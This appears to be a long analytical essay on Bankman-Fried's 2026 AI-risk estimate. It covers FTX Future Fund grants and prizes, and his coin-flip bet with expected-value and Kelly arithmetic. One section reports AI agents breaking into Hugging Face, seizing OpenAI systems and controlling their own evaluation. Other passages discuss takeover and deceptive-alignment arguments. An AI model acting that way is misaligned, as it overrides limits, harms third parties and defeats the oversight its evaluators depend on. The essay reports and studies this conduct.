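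The probabilities of the four parts multiply. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone gives an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives, a 60% chance that some such system then has seriously misaligned long-term goals, a 70% chance that it then takes control, and a 75% chance that everyone dies as a result. The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 25%. So a person can think every part is more likely than not and still arrive at Bankman-Fried's figure. Someone who agreed with the first three numbers but put the last at 15% would get about 5%. Bankman-Fried did not break his estimate down like this, so it is unclear where he would disagree with either of them.

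### What the 2026 incidents can show

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Zvi, agents eventually also took over some of OpenAI's systems and fully controlled the process that evaluated them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Bankman-Fried did not cite these events in the reports by Dellinger and Mint, but the events support his worry better than anything he did cite.

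They bear mainly on the first half of the misalignment argument. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would attack another company, so training can produce behaviour the makers did not intend. The motive METR described is also close to what Christiano predicts, and taking over an evaluation is a small example of gaining control as a means to something else. This makes it hard to claim that such behaviour exists only in science fiction.

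The incidents are much less informative about whether an AI system could defeat humanity, since people found out, investigated and carried on. They provide no evidence about whether a system that did defeat humanity would leave anyone alive. Christiano thinks humanity could struggle to recover from a similar incident with a far stronger model, which he calls GPT-10. Zvi suspects that many people disagree with Christiano on this point because they don't believe such an incident could escalate.

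Security experts tend to be doubters. Zack Korman, who debated Shapira, regards the recent break-ins as a temporary problem and sees no reason to think they are the start of a war between AI and humanity. Hutchins made a video arguing that AI doomers are distorting cybersecurity's priorities. Kaplan compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He considers agents a different matter, but he wants people to work on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. People who hold these views can still take the incidents very seriously, because a company whose product breaks into someone else's computers has a problem whether or not humanity is in danger.

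How much the incidents should change an estimate depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that will turn out fine. Someone who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If a break-in of this kind was twice as likely in the world heading for catastrophe, the odds double to 2 to 3, or 40%. If powerful but clumsy agents were bound to cause some such accident in either world, the odds stay at 1 to 3. Korman's position is close to this second case. A failure that happens early and in plain view is also somewhat reassuring, because developers can study it while the agents are still weak enough to stop.

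### Losing control piece by piece

Bankman-Fried's remark about society being absorbed bit by bit fits a different account of the danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the world even if AI improves gradually and no AI system stages a takeover.

They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army, so it has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. Companies depend on people as workers and customers. People can steer these institutions explicitly through voting and consumer choice, but much of their power comes from the fact that institutions can't function without their work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, people lose that power. Countries that live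 off oil are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition drives the process. A company might keep human staff to review decisions its AI system could make alone, adding 5% to its costs in an industry where profits are 3% of sales. If its rivals drop the review, it has to do the same or go under, even if all its managers think human review is wise. Governments face similar pressure from other governments, most obviously in war. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to press for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can influence what voters ask for. At each stage, it is easier to hand over a little more control than to take any back.

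The gradual version is gentler than the future Shapira describes, in which AI is the best thing that ever happened to the economy until it "severs the link where it listens to humans". In the gradual version, AI may never turn against humans, and every system might go on doing what its owner asked.

Bankman-Fried's two outcomes leave this possibility out. He imagined AI either turning against humanity or working alongside it and following human goals. But even if each AI system followed the goals of some human or company, those owners could be competing with one another, and people as a whole could still lose the ability to change course. People might eventually die if they could no longer defend their claim to land, energy and food, but Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

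The argument that institutions change slowly applies more strongly here than to a sudden takeover. If organisations set the pace, five years is a very short time for AI to absorb large parts of society. Hospitals, courts and tax offices are slow to change their software, let alone hand over their decisions. Kapoor and colleagues also see institutions as a source of stability, and they favour a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

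That is a good reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's timetable, but it only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. A process that takes forty years instead of five can still have the same outcome, and the institutions that are supposed to provide stability might themselves stop needing people. Slowness helps if people use the time to decide which powers they want to keep. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they say that institutions need serious reform. But there is some tension in their programme, because they want to remove bottlenecks that hold back AI's benefits, such as slow drug trials, and some bottlenecks also give people a chance to refuse.

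Bankman-Fried seems to think that reducing the risk depends mainly on the character of the companies that build AI. He told The Economist in October that Anthropic had stood out because it took seriously "the duty to have a positive impact", which he thought could be critical for such a pivotal technology. A developer with a sense of duty might spend longer checking for misaligned goals and refuse to release a model that frightened its own staff. It would still need methods that work, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He also worries that if a careful company built a dangerous model and held it back, someone might steal it, leaving the company in a close race with a less careful rival.

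One company's good intentions would do even less to prevent gradual disempowerment. Its models could behave perfectly and still replace workers who had a say because they were needed. The remedies are mostly up to voters, legislators and the people who run other institutions, and Bankman-Fried had little to say about those remedies in the two articles about the interview.

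## The FTX Future Fund's 2022 probabilities and its grants

Bankman-Fried paid for the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that gave away money to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who led it, published his estimates of how soon AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. This was four years before Goldfine asked Bankman-Fried for a number. Beckstead also offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change his mind.

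### Where the money went

Beckstead ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. In a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sam Bankman-Fried*, Bankman-Fried discussed giving $100 million that year for work on AI and pandemic risk.

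The fund spent quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June (Beckstead et al., *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022). AI received about $20 million, or 15% of the total, less than effective altruism itself ($34 million) or preventing and surviving pandemics ($30 million). But AI had the most grants of any category, 76, because many were small awards to students and researchers. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million for pandemics. The 15% excludes grants indirectly connected to AI risk, such as $2 million for the team behind LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about the subject for years.

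Sources give different totals for the fund's whole life. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives that total for commitments up to 1 September, while the EA Forum entry puts the grants at around $100 million. Part of the gap may be money that the fund promised but never paid.

The largest AI grant in the June update was $5 million to Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. Ought wanted to find out whether people can supervise AI better by checking the steps of its work as well as the final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer programme that taught as many as 100 students about machine learning and AI safety. AI Impacts, a research group, received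 up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that had asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

The fund gave more than 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away largely as they saw fit. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm, usually within 72 hours. The fund reasoned that people who know a field personally hear about promising newcomers before a foundation does. It also tried an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, but this took so much staff time that Beckstead and colleagues did not plan to run another soon.

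### A prize for changing the fund's mind

Beckstead announced the AI Worldview Prize on 23 September 2022, with three months for entries. The fund's interest in AI depended on several hard judgements that he thought outsiders had not examined closely enough. He wrote that worrying about AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or that the fund might be doing too little about it or concentrating on the wrong parts of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was true.

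A large prize makes sense for a funder in that position. If a foundation expects to spend $200 million on a problem, $1.5 million is a low price for an essay showing that the money should go elsewhere, particularly since the foundation pays only if it is persuaded.

The announcement listed three probabilities and the levels to which a contestant would have to move them.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
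|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and, as a result, goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund promised $500,000 for a published analysis that moved any of these probabilities to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either the 15% or the 20% below 3% or above 75%. Contestants could also win $200,000 without moving a probability, by writing the new standard reference on one of the questions or the best critique of the fund's position. There were at least six smaller awards of $15,000 or $50,000.

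The main prizes required a large change from the 15% estimate, either down to 7%, which cuts the odds by more than half, or up to 35%, which triples them. An essay that persuaded Beckstead the right figure was 25% would have reached neither threshold.

The obvious weakness was that the fund itself decided whether it had changed its mind. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit the spending was a mistake. So he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to read some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. This was a real check, but the fund could still save up to $1.3 million by wrongly refusing a prize.

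He defined AGI in economic terms. He asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and counted AGI as having arrived once AI caused a transformation on that scale. A system that caused human extinction would count automatically, even if it had never replaced a worker. The definition therefore covers loss of control to a narrower system, which forecasts of this kind often leave out of both the probability of AGI and the probability of catastrophe given AGI.

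Beckstead did not claim to have a validated model. He called his probabilities fair betting odds, which means that at 15% he would have been about equally willing to stake $15 to win $85 on a catastrophe or $85 to win $15 against one. (Nobody could collect on the first bet if everyone had died, so the definition works better for the date of AGI.)

For the 15%, Beckstead was sympathetic to the work of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a large foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI divided the path to catastrophe into six steps with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. The first step is that the relevant kind of AI becomes possible and affordable to build by 2070. If that happens, Carlsmith's estimates imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe. Beckstead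 thought the estimates were reasonable but the total perhaps a little low, and his own conditional figure of 15% is nearly twice as high. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

Beckstead estimated the date of AGI by blending several rough models. One kind is based only on how long people have been trying to build it. Under the simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, researchers who have failed for *n* years have a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of succeeding in the next *m*. If they started in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, they had failed for 66 years by 2022, and the chance of success in the next 20 is 20/87, or 23%. Beckstead preferred a more cautious version by Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher, which gives 8% by 2036. He then allowed for continued progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning impressed him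 enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but it did not move his estimate far from the other models.

These probabilities were all Beckstead's own. He wrote in a footnote that they did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the people who paid for the fund. Bankman-Fried may have agreed with them, but we can't assume the 15% was his opinion in 2022.

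### Why 15% and 25% can't be compared directly

Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Bankman-Fried's 25%, given four years later, has no such condition, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Multiplying the 15% by Beckstead's 20% probability of AGI by 2043 gives an overall risk of 3%, and using his 60% for AGI by 2100 gives 9%.

Both results are only illustrations, because Beckstead gave no probability of AGI by 2070, the date in his condition. But he described his beliefs in enough detail to estimate one. He said he spread the chance of AGI over the years to 2100 in a rough trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the beginning as at the end. Suppose the yearly chance falls in a straight line from 2*a* to *a* over those 77 years. The total, 1.5 × 77 × *a*, must equal 60%, so *a* is about 0.5%. This gives almost exactly his 20% by 2043, which supports the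 estimate, and about 41% by 2070. He would therefore put the overall risk from AGI built by 2070 at about 6%.

The table below extends the calculation in both directions. Its last column gives the conditional risk needed to reach Bankman-Fried's overall estimate of 25%.

| Chance that AGI arrives | Overall risk if the conditional risk is 15% | Conditional risk needed for 25% overall |
|---|---|---|
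| 20% (Beckstead, by 2043) | 3% | Impossible |
| 41% (estimated from his description, by 2070) | 6% | 61% |
| 60% (Beckstead, by 2100) | 9% | 42% |
| 100% | 15% | 25% |

A higher figure in 2026 could reflect more confidence that AGI will arrive by 2070, rather than a belief that AGI is more dangerous than Beckstead thought. Someone who kept Beckstead's 15% conditional estimate but became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their overall estimate from 6% to 15%. Many people who follow AI have moved in that direction. Aschenbrenner, who had worked with Beckstead at the fund, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Bankman-Fried may also think that AGI is close or already here, given his remark to Goldfine about general intelligence. Shorter timelines might also raise the conditional risk, since researchers would have fewer years to learn how to control AGI.

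The rise from 15% to 25% needs a further explanation. The two men may have counted different dangers. Beckstead's figure covers only loss of control, and he treated the concentration of power, in which people use AI to seize lasting control over others, as a separate problem. A p(doom) often includes both. But Beckstead counted any drastic loss of humanity's potential, so if Bankman-Fried's 25% meant extinction alone, the gap between their views was wider than ten percentage points. The AI break-ins of 2026 might have worried Bankman-Fried, or he might simply be more pessimistic than Beckstead was. The 15% was never his own estimate, so he may not have changed his mind at all.

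### What became of the prize

The contest had about six weeks left when FTX failed. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement warning contestants that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

On 21 November, Open Philanthropy announced that it would run a new contest of its own, with less money and different judges. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that many people had already worked on entries and the foundation did not want that effort to go to waste. An entrant to the original prize, who posts as porby, replied that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a financial incentive, and that the week he spent on it had not taken time from his other safety work. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, was sceptical that such contests add much good work to a field beyond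 what people would have done anyway.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in total, less than half of what the Future Fund would have paid for a single essay that reached one of its thresholds. It kept two of the fund's questions, AGI by 2043 and catastrophe given AGI by 2070, but dropped the thresholds. Judges could reward an essay for changing their estimates or for making a concept clearer. The foundation published the range of its judges' estimates beforehand, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to about 50% for the conditional risk of catastrophe. Bankman-Fried's 25% would have been unremarkable on that panel, even as a conditional figure. The tenfold disagreement about that risk is less reassuring, since the judges worked for the same foundation and had the same research to read.

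The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* named six winners. Most of them argued that AGI was further away or less dangerous than people at the foundation tended to think.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an argument from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich within 30 years, they would see less need to save, because an extra dollar would matter less to them later. If they expected AI to kill everyone, they would see no point in saving. In both cases lenders would demand high interest. Long-term rates were not high, so the market apparently expected neither. This is a clever way to get a forecast from people with money at stake, but it measures what investors believed in early 2023, and they might not have thought very hard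 about the question.

Quintin Pope won the other first prize for a reply to people who fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead while its alignment fails to keep up. They often cite human evolution as a precedent, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time and now pursue many goals that don't help spread their genes. Pope argued that human abilities leapt because people began to pass on what they learned to the next generation, which had been almost impossible earlier in evolution. AI developers already train each system on an enormous store of human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

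David Wheaton argued that ordinary training has less than a 1% chance of producing a model that only pretends to be aligned. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people probably don't pose an existential risk. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from the frequency of comparable events. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each step in a chain like Carlsmith's affects the overall probability.

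The results do not mean that the judges had lowered their own estimates. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. A foundation that already worries about AI also learns more from a good reason not to worry than from another essay that agrees with it. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI.

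### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, quoted by The Block, they said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They expected that many of the grants they had committed would go unpaid and were devastated, according to Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees for the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" the grantees were in and set up an email address for their questions.

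The fund's speed made this worse for some people. In the June update, Beckstead and colleagues described a law student with an offer from a law firm. A regrantor read one of his papers and recommended him, and the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for him to go into biosecurity policy instead. The speed helped him, but someone who made the same choice that autumn might have turned down a salary for a grant that was never paid.

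Grantees who already had their money might have to give it back. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover certain payments from the two years before the filing. These include payments made to cheat creditors and payments made while the company was insolvent without getting anything of similar value in return, as with most gifts. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all of its grants fell within the two years. A charity that had acted in good faith and spent its whole grant on salaries could still owe the money. By April 2023, Reuters was reporting that academics had lost grants and feared they would have to repay others.

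The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, announced without waiting for a demand that it would return all $1.25 million it had received. It said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whether or not the law required repayment. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in a December 2023 settlement to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought information from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, about $6.5 million in payments.

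Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their funding, but it couldn't replace a donor who had talked of giving away $1 billion in a year. In November 2022, it paused most new commitments to fund work on humanity's long-term future. When it resumed in January, it raised its standard for grants because many more projects were competing for its money.

### Was FTX worth it?

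Goldfine asked Bankman-Fried about the fund near the end of the interview, in a chapter of less than two minutes that Shapira titled "Was FTX Worth It?" In Dellinger's paraphrase, he answered that the good the Future Fund did would have made FTX worth it, if not for the fraud. "Fraud" is presumably Dellinger's word, since Bankman-Fried says he committed none. According to BTC-Echo, Bankman-Fried also told Goldfine that he would like to earn money again after prison so that he could donate it.

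The answer depends heavily on the condition that FTX was honest and solvent. Few people would dispute that an exchange like that, giving $132 million to charity in four months, would have been worth having. It is harder to say whether FTX was worth having as it was. The condition also may not make sense, because without the customers' money, FTX and Alameda would have had less to spend, and the Future Fund might have been smaller or might not have existed.

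The best case for the grants is that much of what they paid for outlasted FTX. Students who spent the summer of 2022 learning about AI safety kept that knowledge after FTX collapsed in November, and proofs and survey results are just as useful whoever funded them. Beckstead and colleagues also thought that the fund would have missed most of the opportunities the regrantors chose if it had not used regrantors. The people involved may have gone on to do valuable work that they would never have started without the grants.

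It is hard to say how much good the grants did. The favourable judgements came from the fund's own staff a few months after the first payments, and on several points the staff said it was too early to tell. They had expected other funders to support most of the best staff-chosen projects anyway. If they were right, the fund's grants to those projects mainly saved other funders money. Parker Whitfill, a reader of the update, suggested approving some grants at random so that the fund could later compare successful applicants with similar ones it had turned down. The fund closed within months, too soon for a comparison that would have taken years.

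Even a generous estimate of the good the grants did has to be weighed against the customers' losses of about $8 billion, roughly 38 times the $210 million the fund had committed by September. If a dollar did as much good in a customer's account as in a grant, the grants could not come close to making up for those losses. An effective altruist might answer that a dollar in a well-chosen grant does a hundred times as much good as one in a cryptocurrency trader's account, and that the customers eventually got back the November 2022 value of their deposits. By that reckoning, the grants could have done more good than the losses did harm.

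But the main objection is that the customers had not agreed to fund AI safety research, and taking someone's savings for a good cause is still taking them. This objection largely holds even if the particular dollars came from Alameda's trading profits, because FTX owed its customers billions of dollars that it could not produce when they asked, and the group could no longer use whatever it had given away to pay them. Bankman-Fried claimed that the two companies had enough assets to cover their debts, in which case the gifts would have cost the customers nothing, but the jury did not believe him.

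Dellinger replied to Bankman-Fried that the fraud had also hurt many of the causes he was trying to help. The repayments support this. A charity that returns everything it received has only had temporary use of the money, and it has legal bills as well. The grant may still have done some good if it arrived when nobody else would have provided the money. But Effective Ventures had to find $26.8 million that it could otherwise have spent on its own work, and researchers with no connection to FTX had to compete for less money.

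Bankman-Fried told The Economist in October that even if Anthropic did a great deal to make AI safer, that would not "change the fact that I have a lot of regrets".

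## The coin flip with the world at stake

In January 2022, ten months before FTX failed, Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play. When Goldfine brought up the bet in 2026, Bankman-Fried said he would turn down a real version. He may have changed his mind less than this suggests, because his first answer already included a caveat close to the reason he gave in 2026.

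### The bet and its use in court

Bankman-Fried had agreed on Conversations with Tyler that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, and Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so he is indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and having a 50% chance of saving 200. Few people feel that way about their own money, because a second million dollars would change their lives less than the first. But a Benthamite adds up everyone's happiness, and he has no obvious reason to count the second hundred lives for less than the first.

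Cowen then described the bet and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried agreed, on the assumption that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise people might have colonised the second Earth eventually anyway, and creating it would not double the value of the world. Cowen asked him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried then wondered how a player could know that the bet was genuine, but he put this doubt aside and accepted the "pure hypothetical".

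Cowen objected that a person who keeps playing will end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that the person might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". Asked whether utilitarianism had any implications he could not accept, he named none, though he said expected value becomes very confusing once infinite happiness is possible. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of infinite happiness has the same expected value as a certainty of it. He considered the problem important and unsolved.

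Caroline Ellison described a similar coin flip at his trial in October 2023. She testified that he had talked of being happy to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads would make the world more than twice as good. With a fair coin, that is exactly the condition for the bet to have a positive expected value.

Judge Kaplan mentioned the coin flip when he sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, describing him as someone who would gamble "the continued existence of life on earth" on it. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, posted a reporter's account of the remark with the passage from his own interview. A sentencing judge has to consider whether a defendant is likely to offend again, and Kaplan thought there was a real risk that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad in future.

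An answer to a philosopher's puzzle is weak evidence of what someone will do. Anyone who takes expected value seriously has to say something uncomfortable about this bet, and Bankman-Fried at least said it openly. Ellison's testimony is better evidence because she had worked closely with him and was describing how he thought about risk in general. The coin flip also resembles the fraud in that most of the people who stood to lose had no say in whether he took the risk.

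### What happens after ten flips

A single flip has an expected value of 1.02 Earths (51% of two Earths plus 49% of none), compared with one Earth for declining. If the player keeps staking everything, this 2% advantage compounds, and *n* flips have an expected value of 1.02^*n* Earths. The chance that anything is left after *n* flips is 0.51^*n*, which falls much faster than the expected value grows.

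| Flips | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected value in Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |

After ten flips the expected value is up by 22%, but there is only about one chance in 840 that anybody is still alive. To double the expected value, the player has to keep flipping until the chance of survival is far lower than the chance of winning a national lottery. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly anyone who saw these results would want to play.

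Cowen called this a St Petersburg paradox. In the original version, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, a casino tosses a coin until it comes up heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the number of tosses has no limit, so the total is infinite. By expected value alone, a player should pay everything he owns to play, though he will win $4 or less three times out of four.

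Bernoulli's solution was that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have. He suggested that each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of satisfaction, which would make the ticket worth only a modest sum. Another solution is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If the casino has $1 billion, the expected value of a ticket is about $31.

Neither solution helps Bankman-Fried much. He could not use Bernoulli's, because he had just said that social welfare should not be discounted in this way. A limit on the size of the prize would only determine when he should stop. If the universe had room for 1,024 Earths, a risk-neutral player would plan to stop after ten flips, but would almost certainly destroy everything well before then.

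With no limit on the number of flips, there is no best time to stop, because adding one more flip to any plan raises the expected value by another 2%. But a player who never stops will lose everything with a probability of 100%. Bankman-Fried's hope of an enormously valuable existence is therefore reasonable, though a very long shot, if the number of flips is fixed, but mistaken if the player follows the rule "always play again".

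### The Kelly rule and why he bet more

Gamblers and traders had a standard way to avoid going broke on good bets long before Bankman-Fried started trading. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. Under Kelly's rule, a player who can make the same kind of bet many times stakes the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If he wins an even-money bet with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f*, the average growth rate per bet is *p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*). This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, so a player with a 51% chance of winning should stake 2% of his money.

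A player with $10,000 would therefore stake $200 on the first flip. If he kept staking 2% of his money, he would typically have about $12,200 after a thousand flips. If he staked more than about 4% each time, he would typically lose money over the long run, even though every bet was in his favour. If he staked everything each time, he would be broke after about two flips on average.

Bankman-Fried knew Kelly's rule and thought it too cautious for him. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he imagined someone with $100,000 who could make a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The rule gives a stake of about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would probably bet more like $50,000, because his utility function (the value he put on each amount of money) was closer to linear than logarithmic. He would have no use for 10,000 new cars, but he intended to give the money away,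 and the world's problems were large enough to absorb it.

This argument is right for a small donor. Someone who gives $5,000 a year to buy malaria nets can assume that the next $5,000 will buy about as many, so he has little reason to be more cautious than expected value requires. The argument is much less convincing for a billionaire. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours in 2022, introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give priority to the distant future). A movement that depends so heavily on one donor loses more if he goes broke than it gains if his fortune doubles, because it has to close existing projects when the money disappears and may not find equally good new ones when it has more.

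Bankman-Fried partly conceded this to Cowen. He said he could see how to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively, but that people would have to invent more good ways to spend money before the movement could use everything it was going to have. If good projects are scarce, the second billion does less good than the first, and his utility function should have curved like everyone else's, only at a higher level of wealth.

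The linear argument also assumes that the worst outcome is zero. A donor who loses his own fortune ends up where he would have been if he had never made it. A company that holds other people's savings can end up far below zero, and so can anyone whose failure discredits the causes he supports. Once those losses are included, a bet that looks slightly favourable may be a bad one.

An advantage as small as 2% also disappears if the player has slightly overestimated the odds of winning. At 50% the coin has an expected value of exactly one Earth, the same as not playing, and at 49% it is worth less. Many traders stake half of what Kelly's formula recommends, or less, because they don't fully trust their own estimates. Nate Silver told Fortune that Bankman-Fried, by contrast, was destructive because he combined poor judgement of odds with a willingness to gamble everything.

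But Kelly's rule can't settle whether to bet the world either. Nobody can stake 2% of the Earth on Cowen's coin. And if the value of the world rose with the logarithm of its size, losing everything would be infinitely bad, so no prize could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. People could then never approve a new vaccine or power source unless they were certain it couldn't end the world. Kelly's rule is good advice for a gambler who can make many small bets, but a better reason for refusing Cowen's bet would have to allow some tiny risks to the world.

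### What it costs to refuse

The easiest way to justify refusing the flip is to value a second Earth less than the first. If the second adds a fraction *k* of the first one's value, a flip is worth 0.51 × (1 + *k*), which is more than 1 only if *k* is above 96%, so a discount of 4% is enough. A person might apply one because he cares more about there being some civilisation than about there being a second, or because everyone he knows lives on the first Earth.

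Suppose that each further Earth also adds less value than the one before, so that the total can never exceed some fixed amount. Then no gain is large enough to make up for a very low probability. This proposed solution has drawbacks, which Beckstead worked out with the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*.

They imagine someone on his deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. This is clearly a good trade, so he takes it. Each further ticket multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 99.9%, and each trade looks as good as the one before. After 50,000 trades he has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, with less than one chance in 10^21 of getting it, and he dies that evening.

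Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, all unattractive. A person who makes every trade is reckless, in their terms, and will give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a greater one. Bankman-Fried took this position when he accepted repeated flips. A person who stops at some point is timid. He will refuse to trade some prize, say a 10% chance of a trillion years of life, for a 9.99% chance of a longer life, however long. Or he can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last, but then his preferences are circular, and someone could charge him a fee for every trade and bring him back to where he started.

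Placing an upper limit on value is a form of timidity. It also makes the importance of saving the Earth depend on facts that seem irrelevant. If distant galaxies are already full of happy civilisations, total value may be close to the limit, and losing one planet would hardly matter. Few people think that discovering such civilisations would be a reason to spend less on preventing human extinction.

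Some people prefer to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as impossible, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such a man does not worry about. This rule allows a single flip of Cowen's coin, which has a 51% chance of survival. It rules out committing in advance to fourteen flips, because the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 12,400. But a player who decides on each flip separately faces a 51% chance every time, so he could take all fourteen without breaking the rule.

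These problems are mostly theoretical. Nobody is actually offered the devil's tickets, and a person can refuse Cowen's bet without first choosing a complete theory of value. Recklessness has theoretical problems too, and they are arguably worse. But Beckstead and Thomas make it harder to dismiss Bankman-Fried's 2022 answer as stupid, because anyone who disagrees with him has to accept some other odd conclusion.

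### The 2026 answer

Goldfine and Bankman-Fried discussed the coin flip for more than six minutes in 2026. According to Shapira, Bankman-Fried said he would refuse a real version of the bet because the upside might only get people to a good future slightly sooner, while the downside is permanent. Shapira commented "Ya think?", apparently because he found this obvious.

This is close to the caveat he gave Cowen in 2022. If people would have colonised the second Earth eventually, winning gives them only a head start. He set that possibility aside at Cowen's request, but in 2026 he treated it as the normal case. It probably is the normal case for real bets, since nobody can offer a second Earth in another universe, but companies and governments can take risks to get a technology sooner.

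The reason greatly affects the arithmetic. Suppose humanity has a probability *s* of reaching a good future by the slow route, and that winning the flip gets it there sooner, which adds a fraction *d* to that future's value. Flipping is worth 0.51 × (1 + *d*), and waiting is worth *s*. If humanity is certain to get there by waiting, flipping is worthwhile only if *d* exceeds 96%, which means arriving early must add nearly as much value as the entire future. If arriving early adds only 1% in that case, flipping is worth about half as much as waiting.

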